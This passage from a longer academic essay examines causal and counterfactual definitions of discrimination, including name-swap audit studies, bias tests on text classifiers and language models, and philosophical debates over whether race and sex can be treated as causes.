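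Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, still studied race itself but divided it into elements, some of which a researcher can change. Names, neighbourhoods and dialects are associated with race in the United States, and people can change them. Sen and Wasow also preferred the term "signal" to Greiner and Rubin's "perception". An experimenter controls the name at the top of a résumé but not how the reader interprets it, and rarely learns what that interpretation was.

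Weinberger accepts most of this but criticizes both accounts. A name is a proxy for race, not a component of it, and changing the name is informative only because names and race are correlated outside the experiment. "Perceived race" also cannot simply replace "race" in a causal model. The employer's perception may explain why Jamal did not get an interview, but it cannot explain the grades he earned before the employer had heard of him.

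Weinberger proposes instead what he calls a signal manipulation. Let C be the category, S the signal and Y the decision. The experimenter sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different, and observes Y. An ordinary intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but a signal manipulation uses the usual connection between C and S to choose the new value of S. Similarly, a dealer can't turn a forgery into an original, but could test whether authenticity affects the price by offering the same picture under two descriptions. The method does not always need an experimenter. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the drivers whom police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, when it is harder for officers to see who is driving. If minority drivers make up a larger share of daytime stops than of nighttime stops, that is evidence that officers use race when they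 can see it.

### What the changed name leaves alone

An example from the philosopher Lily Hu shows how much these tests hold fixed. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Jamal, a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school, has applied for a job. Judging whether the employer treated him fairly requires comparing him with a white counterpart, Greg. Hu describes three possible versions of Greg.

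| Counterpart | School | Grade average |
|---|---|---|
| Greg with Jamal's résumé | Same as Jamal's | 3.7 |
| Greg adjusted for the racial gap within the school | Same as Jamal's | 3.9 |
| Greg adjusted for the national racial gap | Nearby, mostly white | 3.82 |

A name-swap test compares Jamal with the first Greg. Suppose the employer interviews everyone with an average of at least 3.8 and never looks at names. It rejects both Jamal and the first Greg, so it passes the test. But if race affects grades, the 2017 criterion compares Jamal with one of the other two Gregs, and the employer fails because it would have interviewed either of them. Suppose a second employer adds 0.2 to Jamal's average to allow for the gap at his school. It treats Jamal exactly like the Greg with 3.9, but it fails the name-swap test because putting Greg's name on Jamal's résumé would remove the allowance. Passing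 the test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

Under the path-specific definitions, a name swap treats everything else on the résumé as a fair route for the influence of race. It agrees with the 2017 criterion only in special cases, such as when race has affected nothing on the résumé except the name. Another essay in Phenomenal World (2020) similarly criticizes research on police violence, because studies of the direct effect of race look for an effect beyond the disparities in housing, education and health that form the background to an encounter with the police.

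Hu also doubted that a more careful causal model would help anyone choose between the second and third Gregs. The gap within a school and the gap across the country are both real, but that doesn't determine which one is fair to use. Hu suggested that people first judge whether a pattern of outcomes is unjust and then draw the causal diagram to match. That may often be true, but a diagram can still show people what they disagree about, as in the Berkeley dispute.

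### What employers do when the name changes

The best-known name-swap experiment, published in 2004, is by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, or one common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names, so the callback rate was about 50 per cent higher for white names.

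In a much larger experiment, reported in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. About 25 per cent of the applicants with distinctively white names heard back, 2.1 percentage points more than those with distinctively Black names. The two studies covered different employers and kinds of job, so comparing their results does not measure progress. Kline, Rose and Walters also sent each company enough applications to compare the companies with one another. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

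Some researchers use live testers instead of written applications. In Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman's 1995 study of bargaining for new cars, the testers were all aged 28 to 32, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. In Milwaukee, the sociologist Devah Pager sent matched pairs of students to apply for jobs, with one of each pair claiming a drug conviction. Employers called back 34 per cent of the white testers without a record and 17 per cent of those with one. For Black testers, the figures were 14 and 5 per cent, so a white man with a conviction did slightly better than a Black man without one. Written applications avoid a problem that Heckman sees with live testers, which is that an employer may notice differences between them that the researcher missed.

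These experiments estimate average effects, and opposite effects in individual cases can cancel out in an average. The 3.2-point gap in the 2004 study means that changing the name would have changed the outcome for at least three in every hundred applications, and for more if some employers preferred Black names.

A name can also suggest a person's class. In 2017, the sociologist Michael Gaddis reported that Americans are less likely to recognise a name as Black if it is popular with highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen or Nia, than if it is popular with less educated ones, such as DaShawn or Tanisha. A researcher who picks the names most readily recognised as Black will therefore tend to pick ones that also suggest a poorer background. Bertrand and Mullainathan had checked their own data for this problem and found no clear relation between a name's callback rate and the education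 of mothers who chose it. But they used few names, and the general difficulty remains. If employers reject Tanisha because they assume she grew up poor, the experiment has detected a response to class, or to an association between race and class, and it cannot separate the two.

### Swapping words in text classifiers

Computer scientists adapted the method to software that sorts text. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, and in 2019, Sahaj Garg and five colleagues pointed out that such classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. They proposed a test called counterfactual token fairness, a token being a word or part of a word. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a text x, and let Φ(x) be the versions of x in which another identity term replaces the original one. The classifier passes if

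|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x), where ε is the largest difference that the tester will tolerate.

The simplest way to pass is to replace all identity terms with one neutral marker before the text reaches the classifier. The classifier then receives identical inputs for the two sentences, so ε can be zero. Garg and colleagues also tried adding a penalty during training whenever the classifier's raw scores for x and x′ differ. Both methods reduced the differences without making the classifier noticeably less accurate.

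But sometimes the score should change. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that gave them equal scores would be wrong about at least one. Garg and colleagues called such pairs asymmetric. They expected to find them mostly among toxic comments, where a slur or stereotype often depends on the group it targets, so they also tried applying the penalty only to comments that people had rated as harmless. This is sensible, but it means someone has to decide which texts should receive the same score before using the test to judge whether the classifier is fair.

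Despite its name, the test differs considerably from the 2017 criterion. It uses no causal model and changes only one word of the text. If a gay writer had been straight, the comment might have been about something else, or never written. The test also concerns the group that a comment mentions, and the writer may not belong to that group.

### Swapping names in language models

Name-swap experiments work better on language models than on employers. A researcher cannot show one employer the same application under two names without arousing suspicion, but can give both versions to the same model from the same starting point and see both answers. This avoids the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference when the question is only how changing the name affects the model's answer. The problem remains for the question of what the applicant's résumé would have said if she had belonged to another group,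 because running the model again cannot reveal that.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that convert documents into lists of numbers, so that a recruiter can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. They varied only the names on more than 500 real résumés, which they compared with more than 500 job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1 per cent of the tests and women's names in 11.1 per cent. These percentages measure how often the models favoured a group, not how strongly.

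In a 2025 study by Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and Mingzhu Tai, five chatbot models scored about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned identities. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these differences would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points.

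In the same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that an instruction not to discriminate, which earlier work had suggested was enough to remove bias, failed to do so when the task was more realistic. They added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, in models that included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wherever a difference appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

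The three results are compatible, because the systems and tasks were different. They suggest that a pass or a fail is weak evidence of how another model, or the same model with different instructions, would perform. Developers have since replaced all of the chatbots in these studies with newer models.

All three studies test what the software would do with the same résumé if it appeared to come from someone else. A program that deleted every name before reading would pass a test that changes only names, but this is fairness through unawareness, which does not guarantee that the 2017 criterion holds. Karvonen and Marks also found that deleting names would not always be enough even to keep perceived race from affecting the result, because the models inferred race from details such as the college a candidate had attended. A college is both a signal of race and a qualification, so a tester cannot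 change that part of the signal without also changing the qualification.

### Kohler-Hausmann's objection

Some critics see this mixing of signals and qualifications as a reason to give up the idea of an effect of race alone. The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes this argument most fully in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes around New York made up as a white man. A shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. The sketch is in effect an audit study, and Kohler-Hausmann agrees that it shows discrimination but disagrees with the usual account of why.

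On the usual account, the shopkeeper discriminates because he would have charged the same man if the man had been Black. That requires two customers who are identical except for race. But Kohler-Hausmann holds that race is a social construction, as she says most academics and judges do. Slavery, segregation and unequal access to work and housing shaped the racial categories, and people learned to interpret bodies and names through them. If so, race affects what everything else about a person means to others. A researcher may give a Black and a white tester the same high-school diploma, but employers who know that many Black neighbourhoods have had worse schools may not treat the two diplomas as equal. The researcher could name a mostly white school on both résumés, or add test scores, but each choice brings in further assumptions about race, so no way of presenting the credential is neutral.

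Even if the researcher managed to cancel all of these associations, in Kohler-Hausmann's view only skin colour or some other mark of the category would remain, without its social meaning. A shopkeeper who disliked that mark would be irrational and perhaps unkind, like one who disliked freckles, but his conduct would not call for a constitutional amendment. The model thus removes from race the history that makes racial discrimination a distinctive wrong.

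Kohler-Hausmann does not conclude that researchers should abandon audits. She thinks people accept the results as evidence because they already agree that Black and white applicants with these credentials ought to get the same answer. Without that agreement, the same kind of result would not persuade them. If a man and a woman go to job interviews in identical skirts and only the woman gets an offer, people will disagree about whether the employer discriminated, because they disagree about what employers may expect men to wear. She also cites the Harvard admissions lawsuit. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that a certain type of male Asian-American applicant with a 25 per cent chance of admission would have had a 36 per cent chance if he were white and more than 95 per cent if he were African-American. Someone could accept those figures and still think they do not show wrongful discrimination.

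The best reply to Kohler-Hausmann is Weinberger's, which uses one of her own examples. She imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would not understand this society, because people make way for Royals, not for capes. Weinberger agrees, but points out that dressing a commoner in a cape is still a good way to find out whether pedestrians treat Royals and commoners differently. The experiment cannot explain why the ranks exist or what is wrong with them, but it does not need to do so to detect a difference in treatment. He argues that Kohler-Hausmann confuses what discrimination is with how to detect it, and that a person's complaint of racial discrimination would be much weaker if she would have been treated the same had she belonged to another race.

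He is right about Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. We do not need a theory of race to see that something is wrong when Jamal gets fewer calls than Greg with the same résumé. Even a result from the study that seems to support Kohler-Hausmann fits his account. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names. The samples were too small to be sure that the two increases differ. If they do, employers gave the same credentials less weight under a Black name, as she would predict, and swapping names detected it.

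The reply is less convincing where there is no single encounter in which to change how a person's group is perceived. Kohler-Hausmann's main concern is policing. In the lawsuit over stop-and-frisk in New York, some of the strongest evidence concerned how commanders deployed officers and used stop counts to judge performance. Those commanders always knew which neighbourhoods were Black or Latino, so there was no moment when they first perceived this and a treatment could begin. An experiment might find that individual officers treat everyone they meet alike, but it would miss a policy that sends most of them to Black neighbourhoods.

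Another dispute is whether a signal of race can be separated from the rest of what a decision-maker sees. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2024) draws on research into how people recognise race to argue that perceiving someone's race is often part of perceiving other relevant features of the situation, and vice versa. An officer may see a movement as threatening partly because the man making it is Black. Weinberger's test can still show that the officer would have reacted differently to a white man, but it cannot divide the reaction into a part due to race and a part due to the threat, because the officer did not perceive them separately.

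## 2020: the objection that group membership is made up of its supposed effects

If an officer cannot perceive a man's race separately from the threat he seems to pose, the reason may be that race and its social associations are not fully separate. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) turned this idea into an objection to causal graphs. Holland had objected that nobody can change a person's sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the graphs misdescribe what sex is, so even an experimenter with unlimited powers would not know what to change.

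### The argument from modularity

The argument concerns graphs such as the one for Berkeley, which has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. The argument has four steps.

1. Causal graphs assume modularity. Each equation describes a separate mechanism, and one could change any of them while the others stay as they are.
2. If sex causes the choice of department, sex must therefore be a trait that exists apart from that choice. It would keep its meaning and its other effects even if men and women chose departments differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this trait "sex-on-its-own".
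3. Many of the supposed effects of sex partly constitute it as a social status. For example, part of what it is to be a woman in our society is that people think some subjects and careers suit her better than others.
4. Changing sex while leaving these things alone is therefore not a well-defined intervention, and neither is changing them while leaving sex alone. The direct and indirect effects that analysts calculate from such interventions are ill-defined too.

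Modularity lets the analyst calculate a direct effect, which requires changing an applicant's sex in the equation for admission but not in the equation for her department.

A causal relation links two separate things over time, as when someone throws a rock and then a window breaks. A constitutive relation holds at a single moment and makes a thing what it is. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom are a water molecule; they do not cause one to appear later. Removing one of the hydrogen atoms leaves a hydroxide ion, a different substance with different properties, so it does not show how water behaves with less hydrogen. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think something similar happens when an analyst removes the social patterns from sex.

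### Catholicism and the pope

They explain the idea with religion, since few people think of being Catholic as a bodily trait. Suppose a researcher wants to know how being Catholic affects some outcome, such as getting a job, and draws a causal graph that also includes Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and belief in papal infallibility (the doctrine that the pope cannot err in certain solemn teachings). It is unclear which way the arrows between these and being Catholic should point. The beliefs do not cause a separate state of being Catholic, and being Catholic cannot cause the beliefs because it is not complete without them.

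Suppose every Catholic gave up Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead. If the graph is modular, this would not change what "Catholic" means or its links to infant baptism and the pope. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider that conclusion a mistake about what Catholicism is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine Clara, a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and has not been to Mass since she was six. A researcher could easily tell employers about Clara and about a more observant Catholic, and compare their reactions. But the comparison would not reveal the effect of a Catholicism without popes, because Clara's opinions do not change the pope's place in the religion. The example depends on papal infallibility partly constituting Catholicism, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explicitly say they are only assuming. They offer no procedure for deciding which features are constitutive.

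Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then apply the example to university admissions. "Math is a male-y thing", they write, meaning that more men than women apply to mathematics departments and that people associate the subject with men. A causal graph treats this pattern as an effect of sex, which an analyst can delete to see how committees would treat women if both sexes applied at the same rate. They reply that deleting it would change what it means to be a woman and what it means to choose mathematics, so the treatment of women in that world would not show whether admissions are discriminatory in ours, where mathematics is still associated with men.

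### Why earlobes do not matter

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social patterns constitute sex, instead of merely resulting from it, by starting with a trait that has no social meaning. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them but, as with Kohler-Hausmann's freckles, this does not seem wrong in the way sex discrimination is. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and did worse in many areas of life, we would want to protect them from discrimination. Being in the earlobe category would then consist partly in being treated this way. They conclude that the groups we worry about must consist in more than a shared physical trait.

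The example shows only that the wrongness of discrimination depends on social facts about the group, which is weaker than the conclusion they draw, because those facts need not be part of what the group is. Publishing someone's address is worse if the person has a stalker, but the stalker is not part of the address. Likewise, a defender of causal graphs can say that sex deserves protection because it has many unjust effects, without treating those effects as part of what sex is. Deciding whether they are effects of sex or part of it requires an account of what sex is, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a systematic defence of their account to other work.

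### One applicant or a whole society

The objection is most damaging to path-specific causal definitions of fairness, which hold some features fixed while sex changes. It is less damaging to the 2017 definition, under which an applicant's department changes with her sex. The calculation would be the same whether the choice of department were an effect of her sex or part of it.

The definition also changes one applicant at a time and leaves the rest of society as it is. If one woman had been a man, mathematics would still be associated with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can alter a feature for an individual, and their argument against modularity is about the social category. It is therefore stronger against calculations that change everyone at once. For example, Kusner and colleagues estimate how many arrests New York's police would have made if every man they stopped had been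 white. In such a city, being white might mean something quite different to an officer.

The comparison still assumes that the applicant's background variables U, which are held the same in both worlds, describe something that does not depend on her sex. Suppose U measures how assertive she is. If teachers admire assertiveness in boys and discourage it in girls, the same behaviour would have a different social meaning if she were a man. An analyst could add an interaction between sex and assertiveness to the equations, so that the trait can have different effects for men and women. But if the meaning of the trait itself depends on sex, it is unclear what "the same U" refers to.

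### Diagrams of what makes up a group

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still want to use models, and propose constitutive diagrams, which would map the practices, beliefs and relations that make a category what it is. People could then argue about which ways of acting on that category are wrong. The diagrams would also lead to a different counterfactual question about how the social meaning of a group would change if some of those practices, beliefs or relations did. For example, what would being a woman mean if mathematics were no longer associated with men?

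The answer to this question would describe a society, not the treatment of an applicant. Two universities in the same country, one with a fair scoring rule and one with an unfair one, would start from the same constitutive diagram, so the diagram alone cannot determine whether a predictor is fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that this also requires a moral theory of which treatment is wrongful given what the category is, but they do not supply one.

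Hu had come closer to a test in the 2019 Phenomenal World essay about Jamal and his possible white counterparts. There Hu recommended starting from the outcomes that a racially just procedure would produce, even if nobody has an exact breakdown in mind. Hu's example is Stuyvesant, a selective public high school in New York that had admitted fewer than ten Black students. Hu argued that people can judge this result only by deciding what elite public schools are for and how much racial balance they should have, and that a causal graph will not help them decide. A predictor could fail such a standard, but the standard applies to groups, so it would not show whether the school had treated a particular applicant fairly.

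In their later joint paper, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, they state that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided, but that each depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of what treatment is fair in light of it. They object that researchers rarely state these assumptions, let alone defend them, and then present the results as value-free science.

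### Which race is in the data

Before asking what race is, an analyst may need to find out what the column headed "race" records. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that race is not a single variable. They adapt a list by the sociologist Wendy Roth, of which the main entries are these:

| Dimension | Usual measurement | Suitable for studying |
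|---|---|---|
| Identity | Open question about how a person identifies | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Box ticked on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | What race a person thinks others see | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and similar features | Discrimination, segregation |

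One person can have different entries in different rows, and the right measurement depends on the question. For police stops, the relevant measurement is how the person looks to an officer, rather than which box they tick on a census form.

Many experiments on causal fairness use data with no record of how race was classified. Jeff Larson of ProPublica told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how Broward County had classified the defendants in the COMPAS data. Police may record race from what people say about themselves, from state records or from an officer's impression, and the race recorded for one person can differ between records within a single jurisdiction. The studies that estimated the effect of race on COMPAS scores therefore changed a variable whose meaning nobody had established.

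Some measures of race may also be affected by the features that race is supposed to cause. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people's racial self-identification changed with their arrest records and class position. If an arrest can change a person's recorded race, the causal graph should have an arrow from arrests to recorded race. If that is the graph's only arrow, earlier arrests are not a descendant of race, and by Lemma 1 a court could use them and still satisfy counterfactual fairness. If race also affects arrests, the analyst needs separate variables for race at different times.

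Splitting race into dimensions makes some of them easier to change separately. A different photograph alters observed race without altering a person's identity. But Hanna and colleagues still describe race as a relation between people and institutions, not a set of ordinary personal traits. They report with approval that public health researchers have moved from measuring the effects of race to measuring the effects of racism. If race appears as the cause of a disease, readers may blame something about Black people's bodies, and officials may overlook the segregation or poor treatment they could change.

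### Weinberger's reply

Weinberger accepts that race is socially constructed but regards it as a status. On this view, names and accents are signals of race but not parts of it, so no constitutive relation prevents changing a signal while holding race fixed.

Weinberger concedes in the journal version of the argument, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), that this does not always work. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics wondered whether viewers had judged Hillary Clinton more harshly because she was a woman. They staged a play in which a man spoke her words and copied her gestures, while a woman did the same for Donald Trump. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked Clinton herself, and wondered why he smiled so much.

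This might show that viewers had not discriminated against Clinton. But people may interpret a smile differently in a man, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Other gestures, and perhaps some of the words, would need adjusting too. As the list grows, changing Clinton's gender becomes hard to distinguish from changing everything about her. Weinberger concludes that where the list of signals has no end, the claim that her gender caused her treatment has no rigorous meaning. Cases lie on a spectrum from few signals to endlessly many, with a name on a résumé near the first end and an hour of conversation much closer to the second.

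Weinberger's main reason for keeping causal tests is practical. An employer may usually reject a candidate out of personal dislike but not because of her race, and the law could not distinguish the two if changing a person's race were no different from changing everything about her. This is a good reason to want a test, but it does not show that one is available in the harder cases. Weinberger also admits that manipulating signals cannot separate race from class, because the researcher must already have separated them when choosing the signals.

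The 2017 definition does badly by this standard. A law-school applicant who asks what her record would have been had she belonged to another race is asking about years of schooling and family life, which is much closer to the Clinton play than to a changed name.

### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think Weinberger avoids the objection instead of answering it. To keep race separate from its constituents, he would have to treat names, universities, economic position and relations of subordination all as mere signals of race. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry. Philosophers call this view "thin" social constructionism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold a "thick" version, in which social facts about a person help constitute her race.

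They answer by accepting the thick view and rejecting the assumption that race and its constituents belong in the same causal model. They start with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson object. In one model the cause is the shade, crimson, and in another it is the colour, red. A single model with an arrow from red to crimson would be a mistake, because nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. But using two separate models is acceptable, and both crimson and red can be called causes of the pecking.

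An alignment, written τ, links the two models. It assigns each detailed description to a general one, so that crimson and scarlet both count as red, and cyan and turquoise as blue. The general model is an abstraction of the detailed one if the alignment is causally consistent, which means that for every detailed intervention i,

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of τ(i) in the general model.

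Changing crimson to cyan stops the bird from pecking, and so does changing red to blue. The condition would fail for a bird that pecked only at crimson, because whether it pecked at a red object would depend on the shade.

For race, the detailed model contains details such as a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and work history, and a theory of race supplies the alignment. Changing someone's race means changing these details so that the theory would assign her to another race. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between them, so race doesn't need to be able to change while all its constituents stay the same.

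In a résumé experiment, let R₁ and R₂ be two résumés that differ only in the name. Many different people could have each résumé, and for simplicity Mossé and colleagues assign it the race that is most common among them. If the alignments are consistent, then

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(R₁)) − P(callback | do(R₂)).

Changing the name then measures the effect of race itself, not just of a name or an employer's perception.

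The equation depends on the assumption of consistency. Suppose an employer's callback rate falls by three percentage points when the name Greg becomes Jamal, and by eight when Harvard becomes Howard, a historically Black university. Both changes alter the race that a reader would most likely infer, but their effects differ, so there is no single effect of race for the name swap to measure. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, in which the average effect must be close to nearly all the individual ones. Here the average is 5.5 points, which is not close to either. The analyst would have to decide how much weight to give each change, which Mossé and colleagues agree is partly a moral decision.

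The rule for assigning a race to a résumé can also give odd results. If both résumés list Howard University, most people with either résumé may be Black, even if the name on one is Greg. Changing the name would then not count as changing race. Mossé and colleagues mention assigning races by probability instead, which would make the change in race partial.

In their view, whether race is consistent enough to serve as a cause is largely an empirical question, and the answer may vary by setting. This improves on the argument from modularity by replacing a general doubt with a question researchers can check, but it leaves open which features make up race and which changes matter morally. Hu's later work, which Mossé and colleagues cite, gives a reason to expect difficulty. It summarises evidence that inferring an applicant's race from a name alone can lead an employer to read the same university,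 home town and work experience differently.

Mossé and colleagues also reinterpret the claim that discrimination calls for a constitutive explanation instead of a causal one. They distinguish treatment caused by a person's membership of a group from treatment caused by the norms that constitute the group. For example, an employer might penalise a father for taking a year off with his baby because it considers childcare women's work. The norms that constitute gender help explain his treatment, although he is not a woman. A test that changes only the individual's group could miss the effect of such norms.

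### Measuring the place instead of the person

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) would stop altering race and sex and examine people's circumstances directly. Their position paper, *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, first posted in 2025, defines a social determinant by three conditions. First, it describes a context that several people share, such as a neighbourhood or a school. Second, social forces such as public investment largely explain why it varies between contexts. Third, if it is an average over people, nobody drew the context's boundaries according to those people's characteristics.

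School funding per pupil in a postal district meets all three conditions, but the district's postal code does not, because the code is only a label and a government cannot improve it the way it can improve funding. The racial composition of a postal district also counts as a social determinant, but that of a "redlined" district does not, because the people who mapped such districts for mortgage lending drew the lines by race.

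Tang and colleagues respond to the suggestion that the effects of race already include such circumstances. They point out that an arrow from race to education may stand for school funding, but intervening on race is not the same as intervening on funding. Some circumstances also do not result from an individual's race. A polluted river, for example, harms everyone who lives beside it. Tang and colleagues propose a measure called Social Determinant Parity, which compares predictions across areas with different levels of deprivation or access to services. Unlike a constitutive diagram, the measure is a test that a predictor can pass or fail, and it requires no counterfactual version of anyone.

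Tang and colleagues' evidence shows that people of the same race and sex can live in very different conditions. In California, the median income of African-American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. These figures do not show how much the areas matter, because people with low incomes often cannot afford to live elsewhere, and the deprivation index is partly based on residents' incomes. Records from a US hospital network are more informative. White women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later on average than those in rich areas, although the network used the same guideline everywhere. In a simulation, giving the poor areas the rich areas' screening pattern raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. The paper does not present this increase as a causal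 estimate.

They also offer a theorem about racial quotas in college admissions. In their model, applicants from a rich region score higher than those from a poor one, minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region, and race makes no difference to scores within a region. A quota can then require a higher score from a majority applicant in the poor region than from a minority applicant in the rich one. They add that, paradoxically, this harm is easier to avoid when the regions are more unequal.

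The paradox does not follow if the college sets one cut-off score for each racial group. Suppose the quota matches the minority's share of applicants. If the regions have identical scores, the two cut-offs are the same. If the rich region does better, majority applicants as a group have higher scores, so their cut-off must be higher to admit the same proportion. Inequality between regions therefore creates the harm in this case. The theorem gives a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding the harm.

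### What each definition of the attribute leaves of the question

The law-school example shows the benefits and drawbacks of redefining the protected attribute. Suppose the applicant's test result is X = 2S + U, where S = 1 if her school was well funded. She has A = 1, S = 1 and U = 3, so X = 5. Members of her group usually attend well-funded schools, and members of the other group do not. The table shows her score under three rules and how it changes when different facts about her change.

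| Scoring rule | Actual score | Only the entry for race | Race and schooling together | Only school funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10X | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 10(X − 2A) | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 10(X − 2S) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If race means only the entry on the applicant's form, the argument from modularity does not apply, because anyone can change the entry without changing anything else. But the first rule then passes a test that amounts to fairness through unawareness and does not show whether her group's better schools raised her score. Changing her perceived race gives a more useful test of how an admissions officer treats her, but it also leaves her schooling unchanged.

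Changing school funding avoids the dispute about race, and it also covers an applicant with A = 1 whose school was poor. The second rule would mark that applicant down for an advantage she never had. The third rule passes every test in the table, which is a good argument for collecting data on schools, but it passes only because funding is the sole route from race to test results in the example. If teachers also expected more of her group, and this added another point regardless of funding, the third rule would lower her score by ten when race and schooling changed together. A test that varied only funding would not detect this, so measuring social determinants can supplement a test for racial discrimination but cannot replace it.

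Changing race and schooling together comes closest to answering the applicant's question. It also fits Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view that schooling may be part of race, because it does not separate the two. But it is still hard to decide what else to change. If her family, neighbourhood, tastes and ambitions all belong to her race, there may be nothing left in U for her to share with her counterpart, and no basis for saying that the counterpart is her. A score that must stay the same through all these changes cannot use any of these features, and may have to be the same for everyone.

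## 2021: which counterfactual worlds are similar enough

Deciding how much else to change when we change an applicant's race means choosing which other world to compare with ours. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, used the philosophy of possible worlds to analyze this choice. They argued that anyone who applies counterfactual fairness has to say what race is, and then which worlds are similar enough to the actual one to use in the comparison.

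Their example is Nora, a Latina applicant rejected by a university. Would she have been admitted if she had not been Latina? They give no scores, so suppose the university admits everyone with at least 70 points, whatever their group, and Nora has 66.

| What changes with Nora's group | Her score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only the entry on her form | 66 | Refused |
| The entry and her schooling | 72 | Admitted |
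| The entry, her schooling and her family history | 69, 72 or 76, depending on the family | Refused or admitted |

The actual Nora and university are the same in both rows. If only the entry changes, the decision stays the same, so the university's rule is fair to her. If her schooling changes too, a better school gives her six more points, which changes the decision and makes the same rule unfair to her.

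### Three views of race

Kasirzadeh and Smart first consider what a counterfactual about race alters, and they describe three views of race. On the biological view, humans divide into a few races by inherited features such as skin colour, hair texture and eye shape. Sceptics reply that races do not exist, because neither geography, appearance nor ancestry divides people in the way the biological view requires. Constructivists also reject the biological view, but they think that history and political power have made race socially real. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, for example, understands racial groups in terms of ancestry, appearance and relations of power.

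They then argue by elimination. A sceptic cannot change Nora's race because there is nothing to change. A constructivist keeps the concept of race to fight injustice, and they doubt that race can vary separately from that purpose. That perhaps leaves only the biological view, on which race is a physical trait that one could change without otherwise changing the person. They reject this view as scientifically outdated and likely to reinforce injustice.

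The elimination is too quick, because someone who thinks that races do not exist can still see that officials sort people into them, and can ask what an official would have done with Nora's file under another label. Kasirzadeh and Smart themselves report that constructivists believe different historical events could have produced very different racial categories, which is already a counterfactual about race. One can also ask about changing a single person's place within the existing categories, and Mossé and colleagues later defined such a change even for the thick version of constructivism. The biological view fits the examples in the 2017 paper badly, because segregated housing and prejudiced employers harm people because of how society treats their group, not because of their genes.

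The argument does support a more modest demand, that the university say what it means by "being Latina." It could mean an entry on a form, as in the first row of the table, or a social position that affects schooling, as in the second. No one can check the university's rule without knowing which meaning it intends.

### Nixon and the button

Even people who agree about race could disagree about which worlds are close enough. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that closeness is vague, and that the same counterfactual can be true under one ranking of worlds and false under another. They add that each ranking reflects a standpoint. An admissions officer may see Nora's school as a fact about her town, while Nora sees it as a result of how her town has treated Latino families.

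The best-known attempt to reduce this vagueness began with an objection by the philosopher Kit Fine. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and the mechanism fails is far more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. If we judge the counterfactual by the most similar world in which he presses the button, it seems to be false.

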